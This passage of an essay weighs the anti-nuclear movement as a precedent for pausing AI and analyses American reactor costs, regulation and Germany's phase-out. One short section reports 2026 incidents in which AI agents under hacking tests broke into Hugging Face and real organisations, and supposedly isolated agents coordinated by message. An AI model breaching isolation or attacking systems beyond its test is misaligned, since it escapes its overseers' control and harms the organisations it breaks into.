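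Korzekwa has a related doubt, which he calls the biggest reason to question his own conclusions. Much of the value of nuclear power was cleaner air, which no company could charge for. A technology may be worth trillions of dollars to society but only a few billion to anyone who could build it, which would make resisting it less impressive than it looks. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that they expect this too.

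One of Harrison's readers objected that no industry in his case studies had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might be. Harrison answered that what companies could spend is different from what they do spend. He expected AI companies to be spending less than the £150 million a year he gave for lobbying on climate policy. European campaigners against genetically modified crops won even though American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and one of them, Monsanto, spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe.

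This comparison no longer holds up well. The same reader pointed out that American technology lobbying totalled $957 million in 2023 alone, though AI accounted for only part of it. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The network supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who do not, and its backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Election spending is different from lobbying, but the network's starting funds equalled about 70% of what the biotechnology companies had spent on lobbying in six years.

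When Harrison wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, while the largest oil companies were together worth roughly $1 trillion. He considered the oil companies the more formidable opponent and took some comfort from the difference. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it may soon be worth more than that whole group of oil companies.

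Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British group, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade. He told Transformer that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish, "and yet they did it anyway". This example answers the objection about money better than nuclear power does. But the campaign took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to end the British slave trade, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. Many supporters of a pause think they have much less time.

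Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for governments' strategic interest in AI. Harrison notes that Germany closed its last reactors even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. The closures cost money but didn't give a rival power a military lead. The separate movement against nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. In the early 1980s the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, a halt to testing, making and deploying the weapons, collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states. President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told them "I'm with you". Harrison credits the protests with 20 to 40 points of influence on Reagan's change of approach, but only 5 to 15 on the arms treaties that followed. He also conceded to his critic that AI matters more strategically than any of his cases.

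### Counting the campaigns that failed

All six of Harrison's main case studies ended with at least a partial success for protesters, because he looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protest might have helped. He could have found the same six whether campaigners had opposed twelve technologies over the past century or six hundred. A supporter of a pause therefore cannot learn from his cases whether the success rate is closer to one in two or one in a hundred.

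Popular opposition has often failed to stop a technology. English weavers broke machines in the 1810s but did not stop mechanical looms, and opponents of the railways also failed. In France, the state built its nuclear reactors despite large protests by campaigners in the 1970s.

Several of the successes were also local. European governments stopped approving new GM crops around 1999, and European farmers now plant about 100,000 hectares of them, while American farmers plant over 70 million. Public pressure led Harvard to call off a test flight for a geoengineering experiment, but a start-up called Make Sunsets later released small amounts of sulphur from balloons over Mexico. Mexico then banned such experiments. People who object to GM crops in European fields get most of what they want from a halt in Europe. Supporters of an AI pause fear what a single system could do to everyone, so a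 halt in one region wouldn't be enough for them.

Counting only famous cases can also hide successes. Another reader told Harrison that when protesters win early, people later assume the technology was doomed anyway, and he agreed. In 1971, the Senate cut funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that had received over $1 billion of public money, after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it. Harrison left it out of his main cases because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying. That was reasonable, but he included nuclear power even though American reactors also had rising costs.

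Suleyman's sample has the opposite bias. Economists call a technology general-purpose only once it has spread through the economy, so everything on his list spread, and the list excludes anything that campaigners stopped early. A fair test would use technologies that looked valuable and met organised opposition, chosen before anyone knew how the campaigns would end. Neither Suleyman nor Harrison does this. Kitschelt's comparison of four anti-nuclear movements comes closer because it includes France, but it covers only one technology.

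### Accidents and movements built beforehand

Supporters of a pause often accept that they can't win in ordinary times and expect a warning shot to change this. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. He can't say how much these events turned people against the technology and how much they were just useful examples for people who already opposed it. He also warns that nobody can control which lesson the public draws. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason not to have reactors at all.

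Campaigners sometimes succeed without an accident. Harrison's companion study, *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, drew on 70 to 80 hours of research, including a survey of six historians, to examine the European movement against GM crops. The movement won a de facto moratorium without a clear warning shot. The cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease set off the protests, though neither involved GM crops.

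Johannes Ackva argued that southern Germany's long history of environmental protest made later protests against a new railway station possible. He was replying to a sceptic who doubted that small protests grow into large ones, and who thought a group that had not grown for many months probably never would. The sceptic had taken part in the station protests and in protests against an American copyright bill, and remembered little organising before either took off. The station was apparently the one in Stuttgart, the capital of the state where campaigners occupied the Wyhl site in 1975.

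Ackva argues that a movement like PauseAI has to exist when an incident makes people worry about AI, but doesn't have to grow steadily or cause the change by itself. His evidence is the Fukushima accident, after which a strong environmental movement helped produce mass protests in Germany while, he says, almost nothing happened in other countries. This overstates the contrast, because Italian voters also rejected nuclear power that year and Japan shut down all its reactors. But earlier campaigning helps explain why the German protests were so large.

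Da Rui and Fournes build their plan for PauseAI on the same idea. They list five conditions for a pause: visible public support, agreement among experts and leaders that pausing is responsible, enough political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use treaty design, and the capacity to turn an event into political action. They think PauseAI can help with the first, third and fifth. They describe meeting Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is some evidence that politicians lack political incentives more than arguments, though politicians also say such things to be polite.

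### The test of 2026

In June 2025, NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* observed that AI had not yet had a triggering event. It suggested possibilities including an autonomous weapon going badly wrong, a disastrous health care decision, sudden mass unemployment and a data breach that harmed millions.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

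The companies responded quickly. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and made a larger stop in September. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

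By the end of November no government had ordered any company to stop training. OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and it resumed preparing its largest training run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the attack. These pauses were real restraint, perhaps more than many people would have predicted a year earlier, but the companies can end them whenever they like.

Governments acted faster after nuclear accidents because they already had the power to act. The American regulator stopped issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island, and seven German reactors were off the grid within a week of Fukushima. No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so nobody in Washington could have done the equivalent in July without a new law. Ackva omits this. Even a movement that is ready for an accident needs an official who can act within days, and nuclear regulators had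 that authority long before the protests grew large.

The events of 2026 are a poor test of Ackva's claim. He expects an accident to matter where a strong movement already exists, and PauseAI was still very small. The accident led to voluntary measures, as he would predict without a large movement, but someone who thinks accidents make little difference would predict the same. The year's events do count against the simpler hope that a serious incident will be enough by itself.

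The incidents may also have been too remote from ordinary life. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it frightened many thousands of people into leaving their homes, while the attack on Hugging Face had no such visible effect. It may also be too early to judge, since Italians voted on nuclear power the year after Chernobyl.

### Learning from a movement one thinks was wrong

The attack changed some minds. One writer who had balked at regulating AI like new medicines came to favour an indefinite pause. He compared AI with nuclear technology, where he thought burdensome rules had done good. Others who take encouragement from the anti-nuclear movement think it made the world worse. Korzekwa calls public support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". A reader of Harrison's study, who supports both an AI pause and nuclear power, said it first felt strange to learn from protesters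 who had been wrong.

His solution was to separate a movement's goals from its methods. One can study whether protests changed German policy without deciding whether Germany should have kept its reactors. Harrison agreed, and added that he would have lost much of the evidence by studying only movements he approved of. This reasoning is sound within its limits, since one can regret an election result and still learn how the winner's campaign worked.

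But some methods work only for certain goals. Harrison found that opponents of GM crops talked mostly about injustice and particular companies, which they gave names such as "Monsatan", rather than about risk. His critic on lobbying worried that if AI campaigners copied this, politicians would respond to the loudest voices. The critic wanted politicians to listen to scientists, permit a great deal of narrow AI, and stop only systems that might kill everyone. If movements win mainly by making people angry at a whole industry, their methods may not produce rules this specific.

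Opponents of nuclear power could make progress by delaying any plant or raising its cost, and in their view every plant they prevented reduced the danger. Korzekwa points out that AI may be different. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system could endanger everyone. He concludes that matching the anti-nuclear movement's success would then be inadequate. The United States still gets about a fifth of its electricity from reactors the movement failed to stop, and supporters of a pause could not accept a similar share of powerful AI systems going ahead.

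## How changing rules raised the cost of reactors

Opponents of nuclear power could gain from delay because a utility pays for a reactor years before it can sell any of the electricity. Safety rules that changed during construction also caused delay, whether or not anyone intended it. This regulatory ratchet operated in the United States from the late 1960s to the 1980s. It raised the cost of reactors, but estimates of its share of the increase range from about a fifth to well over half.

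### A new rule in a half-built plant

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables. Several safety systems meant to back one another up all depended on cables in that room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with new fire protection standards. The industry has complained ever since that they are excessive, according to a 2022 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

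A utility that had not started building could meet a new rule on separating cables by changing its drawings, but one that had already laid the cables had to redesign the routes, tear out work that had been correct under the old rule, redo it, and document the result for inspectors. Electricians who returned to finished rooms got in the way of other trades and delayed them. The utility also had to keep paying supervisors, engineers and guards until the job was done. AI Impacts singles out these changes during construction as especially damaging.

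Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, use a simple model of the effect. Let R be the work that crews do, including rework, as a multiple of the work originally planned, and let p be their productivity relative to a well-run site. Labour hours then rise by a factor of R/p. For a typical American plant that opened in 1987, they take R as 1.33 and p as 0.75, so crews work 1.77 times as many hours. The schedule lengthens by a factor of 0.7 + 0.3 × R/p, or 1.23, so a project planned for six years takes almost seven and a half, even if every delivery arrives on time.

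New rules usually had a reason, as the fire standards did, which is partly why so few were withdrawn. Officials may be blamed for an accident if they refuse to add a rule, but not for a plant that a utility decides not to build. The Atomic Energy Commission had some reason to consider cost because it also promoted reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, had no such reason. Since 1988, however, its "backfit" rule has generally required staff to show that a new demand on an existing plant would make it substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. By 1988, American utilities had not ordered a reactor for ten years.

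### What delay costs

Economists usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it at once and pay no interest during construction. Suppose that cost is C, and that the utility spends it evenly over T years, borrowing each year's share at an interest rate r. The first year's share gathers interest for T − 1 years, the next for T − 2, and the last for none. Adding up the instalments gives the utility's debt on the day the plant opens:

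(C/T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1)/r

At 10% interest, a plant costs 1.22C if it takes five years to build and 1.78C if it takes twelve. The delay adds about 46% to the cost, even if the utility uses no more concrete and employs no more people. The table repeats the calculation for 4%, the rate Forsyth and colleagues use, and for 13.4%, the average yield on A-rated utility bonds in 1980.

| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years | Added by delay |
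|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.08C | 1.25C | 16% |
| 10% | 1.22C | 1.78C | 46% |
| 13.4% | 1.31C | 2.19C | 68% |

The bottom row overstates the burden in constant dollars, because much of the interest lenders charged in 1980 only made up for inflation. But utilities still had to find the cash, at a time when many had very little.

The formula also assumes even spending, but a delay costs more when it comes late than when it is spread over the whole project. At 10%, a utility that finishes building in five years and then waits seven more for permission to operate owes 2.38C, compared with 1.78C if it spreads its spending evenly over the twelve years. At the same rate, even the ten-month halt in operating licences after Three Mile Island would have added about 8% to the cost of a plant that was ready to run.

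American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. The example of a build lasting twelve years instead of five has the same ratio, so it shows roughly how much the longer schedules added. At 10% interest, they multiplied the cost by 1.46. If the ninefold increase includes interest, other causes must account for a factor of about six, and if it excludes interest, they must account for the full factor of nine. Delay made the plants considerably more expensive, but most of the increase must have come from what utilities bought and whom they paid during construction.

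### Hearings and lawsuits

Until 1989 an American utility needed a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it. The regulator had to hold a public hearing before granting the permit, and people with a stake, such as the plant's neighbours, could demand another before it granted the licence. They could question the company's witnesses, call their own, and challenge the decision in federal court. The licence hearing gave them much more leverage, because by then the utility had spent nearly all the money and was paying interest on it.

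The best-known lawsuit concerned Calvert Cliffs, a plant in Maryland. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not taken the country's new environmental law seriously, and that the commission had to weigh a plant's environmental effects itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes the environmental impact statements that followed as complicated and expensive. It adds that the commission had reported rising costs in March 1968, three years before the ruling and 11 years before Three Mile Island. It also notes that some of the increases affected coal plants.

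New safety rules could also give opponents new ways to delay a plant. After Three Mile Island, the regulator required evacuation plans that depended on local police and officials. In 1983, Suffolk County on Long Island decided that the area around the Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to take part. The owner finished the plant and ran some tests at low power, but in 1989 it agreed with New York State to close Shoreham before it had sold any electricity commercially. The plant had cost about $6 billion. Campaigners did not need to prove that the reactor was unsafe, because delay alone added to the interest on the project.

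Few plants met this fate, and none of the main cost studies counts the months that opponents added. Forsyth and colleagues leave political and legal delays out of their model. Since 1989 a utility has been able to apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant, which removes most of the risk of a long hearing after construction. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were built under this kind of licence and still cost more than twice the original estimate.

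### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Every country with reactors limits the radiation that workers and the public may receive. Many follow international guidance that workers should receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. A person typically receives two or three a year from natural sources. Most regulators also apply the ALARA principle, which requires doses below the limit to be "as low as reasonably achievable", so an operator who meets the limit must keep reducing exposure until further reductions are no longer worth the cost.

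ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, so no dose is entirely safe. The usual estimate is that 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points, so on the linear model 10 millisieverts raises it by about 0.05 points. Under the model, the expected number of cancer deaths depends only on the total dose, so it is the same whether ten people receive 1 millisievert each or one person receives 10.

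In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told utilities to add equipment that cut routine radioactive releases wherever it cost less than $1,000 for each 10 millisieverts removed from the total dose to people living nearby. If each 10 millisieverts causes 0.0005 deaths, that limit comes to $2 million for each death prevented.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who works on a new reactor design, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that regulators did not keep to any such price in practice. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, popularised the argument in a review. In their view, regulators treated a cost as reasonable as long as nuclear electricity stayed competitive with other kinds. Whenever builders saved money, regulators could require them to spend the savings on lowering doses, so nuclear power could never become much cheaper than coal. Devanney also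 rejects the linear model. If the body repairs the damage from small doses, money spent on removing them prevents no deaths.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, defend both the linear model and the ALARA principle. Critics of the model call the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts weak or inconclusive. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that these critics often pick studies that suit them, and that other research puts the risk at low doses well above the accepted estimate. The United Nations committee on radiation and the main international bodies have repeatedly considered rival theories and kept the model, because the rivals lack good human data at low doses. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that critics misread ALARA, which requires operators to weigh the cost of each reduction and so allows them to stop. Engineers also use the linear model to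 estimate how many people an accident would harm, so dropping it would affect more than routine doses.

Guerra and Khlaaf are right about what ALARA means, but Devanney's complaint is about how officials applied it. Guerra and Khlaaf partly concede this when they write that excessive caution "should be addressed practically where needed", and they give no figures for what ALARA has cost. Still, Devanney probably overstates how much ALARA raised costs. Many of the expensive changes of the 1970s and 1980s, such as separate cables and evacuation plans, dealt with accidents rather than routine doses, and regulators could have demanded them without any rule on keeping doses low.

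### What the cost studies found

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which examined the construction costs, excluding interest, of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers normally expect costs to fall as builders gain experience. Frequent switches to new designs could have explained the increase, so the paper also examined separately the four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

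They then broke down the cost of one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. The price rose steeply even though the reactor stayed the same. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes made up 72% of the increase. The engineers who compiled the figures for the Department of Energy blamed a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign and rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted.

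To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one part of the plant, the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its dimensions did not change between 1976 and 1987, but by the end of that period crews were installing about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell five or six times more slowly. After 1987 Westinghouse changed the design so that air could cool the building without pumps, which required a steel shell five times as thick. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase in the building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work, about 30% to research and redesign, and about 40% to crews becoming less productive for other reasons.

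The 30% figure is probably the best-known estimate of what regulation cost, but it is easy to misuse. The direct cost of the containment building was 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, and the researchers had to judge how to divide the fall in productivity among its causes. The figure also leaves out less direct effects of regulation. Westinghouse redesigned the building partly for safety, and repeated rework caused some of the loss of morale. The researchers call interference the cause most directly related to the rules, but they don't claim it was the only one.

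Forsyth and colleagues' estimate is lower. They compared the typical plant that opened in 1987, which took 98 months and had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion, with one of the better-run plants of the same size and year, which took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion. With interest, the cost gap was $1.31 billion. They attributed 41% of that gap to designers and managers, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. They attributed only 13% of the delay to the regulator.

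The model assumes that the regulator caused all the rework that came from starting to build with an unfinished design, because the commission so often ordered design changes in those years. Forsyth and colleagues call the exercise stylised. The comparison also misses much of the ratchet, since both plants were built under the rules of the same decade, and the $1.46 billion already includes what those rules cost a well-run plant. The 22% therefore measures the regulator's part in the cost difference between good and ordinary projects, and does little to explain why reactors cost so much more in 1987 than in 1967. The comparison does show that some companies could build under the same rules for little more than half the usual price. They may have been better managed, or lucky enough to have fewer changes imposed on them.

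### France and South Korea

To compare reactor costs internationally, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world. According to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, costs rose much less elsewhere than in the United States and fell steadily in South Korea. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently grow more expensive.

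Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to “Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors”*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a slow project. They also thought the French figures were too low. The French state auditors had put construction at €73 billion, leaving out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Adding those and €23 billion of interest brought the total to €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Outside South Korea, costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s on.

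Overnight cost, which leaves out interest, is the better measure of whether reactors became harder to build, while full cost, which includes it, is the better measure of what delay did to the companies paying for them. The criticism of the French and South Korean data is more serious. (Lovering and her colleagues were also criticised for not sharing their data, and have since published it.) But even in Koomey and colleagues' figures, France does not resemble the United States. Interest added 28% to the cost of the French programme, against the 78% that the formula gives for a twelve-year project at 10%.

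Reactor costs also rose in France, where one state-owned utility built long series of similar reactors and campaigners had little influence on the government. This makes it hard to blame American regulation alone for rising costs. The increase was smaller than in the United States, though, and the nuclear agency of the OECD group of rich countries cites France, Japan and South Korea as evidence that suitable government frameworks can keep costs and risks down (NEA, 2020).

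South Korea's experience suggests that rising reactor costs are avoidable. The country first imported large reactors already developed elsewhere, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants. The Cato Institute article puts recent overnight costs in South Korea and China at around $2,800 per kilowatt of capacity, with a caveat about the quality of the data. Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland cost more than $8,000 per kilowatt, and Vogtle more than $11,000. A South Korean company's four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates may come to around $4,000, so at least some of the cost advantage appears to extend to reactors built abroad.

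The American regulator certified South Korea's main reactor design for use in the United States in 2019. This makes it unlikely that the whole cost gap comes from South Korea accepting a less safe reactor, though the two countries' rules may not cost the same to follow.

### How much regulation explains

Devanney thinks American nuclear power could cost $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better rules, compared with the $70 to $120 he gives for actual plants. That would make regulation responsible for more than half the price. AI Impacts takes a similar view and supports it with a calculation that uses South Korea's construction costs, about a quarter of American costs, for the United States. This attributes the entire difference to regulation, but South Korean wages are much lower, and wages for labourers and engineers make up a large part of what a reactor costs.

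People who see regulation as one cause among several point to the way companies ran their sites. In a survey of American nuclear projects around 1980, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials or working in overcrowded areas. Rules can cause some of this lost time, but they don't explain why workers lacked tools. The Breakthrough Institute cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and was still built in six years, for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

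The high cost of recent Western plants is also hard to attribute mainly to changing rules. Builders at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina started with incomplete designs and suppliers who had not made nuclear components for decades. They installed concrete at between one-eighth and one-thirteenth of the rate the industry had assumed. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners abandoned V.C. Summer after spending about $9 billion. Regulators did contribute, and Vogtle's owners and builders fell into an $800 million dispute over delays in getting key approvals. It is also plausible, as Devanney's supporters could argue, that the country lost its suppliers because overregulation had stopped construction, but the collapse in demand that led utilities to cancel orders from 1974 would have put many suppliers out of business anyway.

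Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Counting only inspectors' interference on site gives a share of the cost increase close to the 30% that Eash-Gates and colleagues found for the containment building. Adding paperwork, redesigns and demoralised crews could raise the share well above half for plants built between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Changing rules seem to have been a main cause of the rise in American reactor costs in those years, and probably the largest. There is much less reason to think this about plants built in the past twenty years.

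Reactors might not have sold well even if they had been cheaper. According to the Cato Institute article, a new American plant built at $4,000 per kilowatt would produce electricity at about the same cost as coal but at a higher cost than natural gas. Gas is much more expensive in Asia, which helps explain why governments there kept building reactors. In the 1970s nuclear power's main American rival was coal, so an effective cap on nuclear costs would have mattered more then.

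The extra cost was not all waste, since more expensive reactors have generally been safer by some measures. Whether the extra safety was worth the money and what the country lost by not building reactors are separate questions.

### The rules since 2025

The United States has recently begun to loosen its rules on reactors. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors without limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In February 2025 President Trump gave the White House budget office oversight of the rules of independent agencies, including the commission. On 23 May he ordered the commission to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months, to review all its regulations, and to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. He also set a target of ten new large reactors under construction by 2030.

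Other changes let some companies avoid the commission. Under a pilot programme, the Department of Energy can itself authorise reactors outside its own laboratories. It has promised that designs it approves will get faster treatment if their owners later want a commercial licence. In October 2025 the commission agreed to focus its reviews of these designs on new risks. The White House also withdrew the common rules on environmental impact statements, leaving each agency to write its own.

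Guerra and Khlaaf attribute much of this to AI companies, which want electricity for data centres sooner than anyone can build reactors under the old procedures. They think officials who want reactors quickly should not decide how much radiation is acceptable. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* objects that moving licensing to the Department of Energy brings back the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in the 1970s, when it took licensing away from the agency that promoted reactors. It says the administration has since overhauled nuclear safety rules without public comment, and that the department has reportedly revised many of its own safety and security directives in secret. It warns of a "deregulatory ratchet", in which officials remove one layer of review, find that construction is still slow, and remove the next.

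That warning is reasonable, because the 18-month limit applies to the stage when delay costs least. Suppose a company has spent 5% of a plant's cost when it applies for a licence. At 10% interest, waiting two extra years for the licence adds about 1% to the total, while a two-year delay at the end, with all the money spent, adds 21%. The commission can decide applications faster, but it can't finish a company's design or train its welders, so shorter reviews alone are unlikely to make American reactors cheap.

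Changes to ALARA and to the rules on design could save more, but it is too early to tell because no company has yet finished a large power plant under the new rules. Investors also have to consider how long those rules will last, since most of them rest on presidential orders that the next president can withdraw. A utility that starts building in 2027 could easily still be building when the next president takes office.

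## What the stall cost, and when caution is worth the price

Any estimate of what the stall cost starts with a guess about which fuels generated the electricity that the unbuilt reactors would have produced. Economists then add up the extra cost of generation, the damage from the extra carbon dioxide, and the deaths from the extra air pollution, and subtract the benefits of a lower accident risk and less waste to store. The guess about the replacement fuel usually affects the estimate more than any later step.

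### The American estimate

In an estimate for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger supposes that nuclear power replaces coal for a fifth of American electricity. He chose a fifth because the grid has already gone through a shift of about that size. Between 2010 and 2022, coal fell from 45% of generation to 20%, while gas rose from 24% to 40% and wind from 2% to 10%. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is 800 million. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what they spend on electricity.

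The $20 is the least certain number here. It matches the gap between the $50 per megawatt-hour Devanney gives for coal and the $30 he gives as his lowest figure for reactors under better rules. Heninger's calculation with South Korean construction costs puts nuclear power at $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal. But rules explain only part of South Korea's advantage, so better rules alone would probably have saved less than this calculation suggests.

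Heninger estimates deaths using rates from the statistics website Our World in Data, which gives 25 deaths for every million megawatt-hours from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. Replacing 800 million megawatt-hours of coal power a year with nuclear would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year and cause about 20. Most of the deaths in the nuclear rate come from the evacuation around Fukushima, and Heninger is unsure whether to count them. The switch would also avoid roughly 640 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, worth about $30 billion at the American government's estimate of $51 in damage per tonne.

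All of these benefits shrink if the reactors replace gas. Heninger calls the saving on electricity "marginal" in that case, because gas became so cheap in the United States. The table compares the two cases. Heninger did not put a monetary value on the deaths, so the last two columns value each at $8 million, close to the figure economists used in an early study of Germany's phase-out.

| Fuel replaced | Cheaper electricity | Carbon damage avoided | Deaths avoided per year | Value of those deaths | Total per year |
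|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 | $160 billion | $206 billion |
| Natural gas | about zero | $20 billion | 2,000 | $16 billion | $36 billion |

Assuming the reactors would have displaced gas instead of coal cuts the total by more than four-fifths. Most of the reactors that utilities cancelled would have opened in the 1980s and spent their first decades displacing coal, their main rival at the time. A reactor opening in 2015 would mostly have displaced gas. The stall therefore did much more harm in its early years, which a single annual figure doesn't show.

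Utilities also cancelled many of those reactors because they no longer needed the electricity. If they had built the reactors anyway, these would have displaced coal plants that customers had already paid for, and the country would have saved only the cost of fueling and running the coal plants. The $16 billion would shrink or become a loss, but most of the lives would still have been saved.

A better objection, from a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that nuclear power looks safe partly because governments regulated it heavily and let it grow slowly. Heninger's estimate does combine the safety record of expensive reactors with the price of cheap ones. But even if looser rules had made reactors ten times as deadly, generating 800 million megawatt-hours a year would have caused about 240 deaths annually, still far fewer than generating the same amount from gas. Reactors would have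 to be about a hundred times as deadly to match gas, and about eight hundred times as deadly to match coal.

The estimate leaves out two larger factors: the cost of storing waste and cleaning up after accidents, and the spread of nuclear weapons, which civilian reactors can make easier. Heninger notes that concern about proliferation cannot explain why countries that already have nuclear weapons, such as the United States, avoid building reactors. But if the United States had built cheap reactors, it would probably have exported more of them, and nobody has a good way to put a value on the added risk of nuclear war.

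### Germany after Fukushima

Germany offers better evidence because its government closed working reactors on known dates. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records from German power plants to work out what replaced the reactors. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes the method. The three economists trained a machine learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures as they happened and once with the reactors still operating. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

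Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. Wholesale electricity prices rose. According to figures AI Impacts took from the study, the closures added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in carbon damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

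The economists' 2019 working paper put the total at about $12 billion a year, which implies a value of nearly $8 million for each death. They lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published version. Deaths account for most of the total in both versions, so it depends heavily on how many are attributed to pollution and the value placed on each. Even without a price on those deaths, there were about a thousand additional ones a year in the earlier figures, in exchange for a small reduction in the risk of an accident.

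Jarvis and his colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, more than twice the official Japanese estimate for Fukushima, closing the reactors would avoid an expected €500 million a year in accident costs. Even the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost is six times that.

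This result assumes that the accident's cost is limited. If an accident cost €5 trillion, more than Germany's annual GDP, closing the reactors would be worth €5 billion a year, and the phase-out might have been a reasonable precaution. No nuclear accident has come close to that cost, and it is hard to describe one that would.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests they may not have known what it cost. Nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant, whereas many Germans remember being afraid after Chernobyl. Poor information probably explains only part of this support. Some people knowingly prefer a steady, dispersed loss to a small chance of having to abandon a region, and the value the economists assign to an accident may not capture that preference.

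### Aaronson's warning and Alexander's exception

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the nuclear example to AI in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world, but that by driving up the cost of reactors they forced it to rely on fossil fuels and "created the conditions for the climate catastrophe of today". He took this as a reason to distrust anyone's detailed prediction about AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic. He also worried that if critics called every rude or mistaken chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening.

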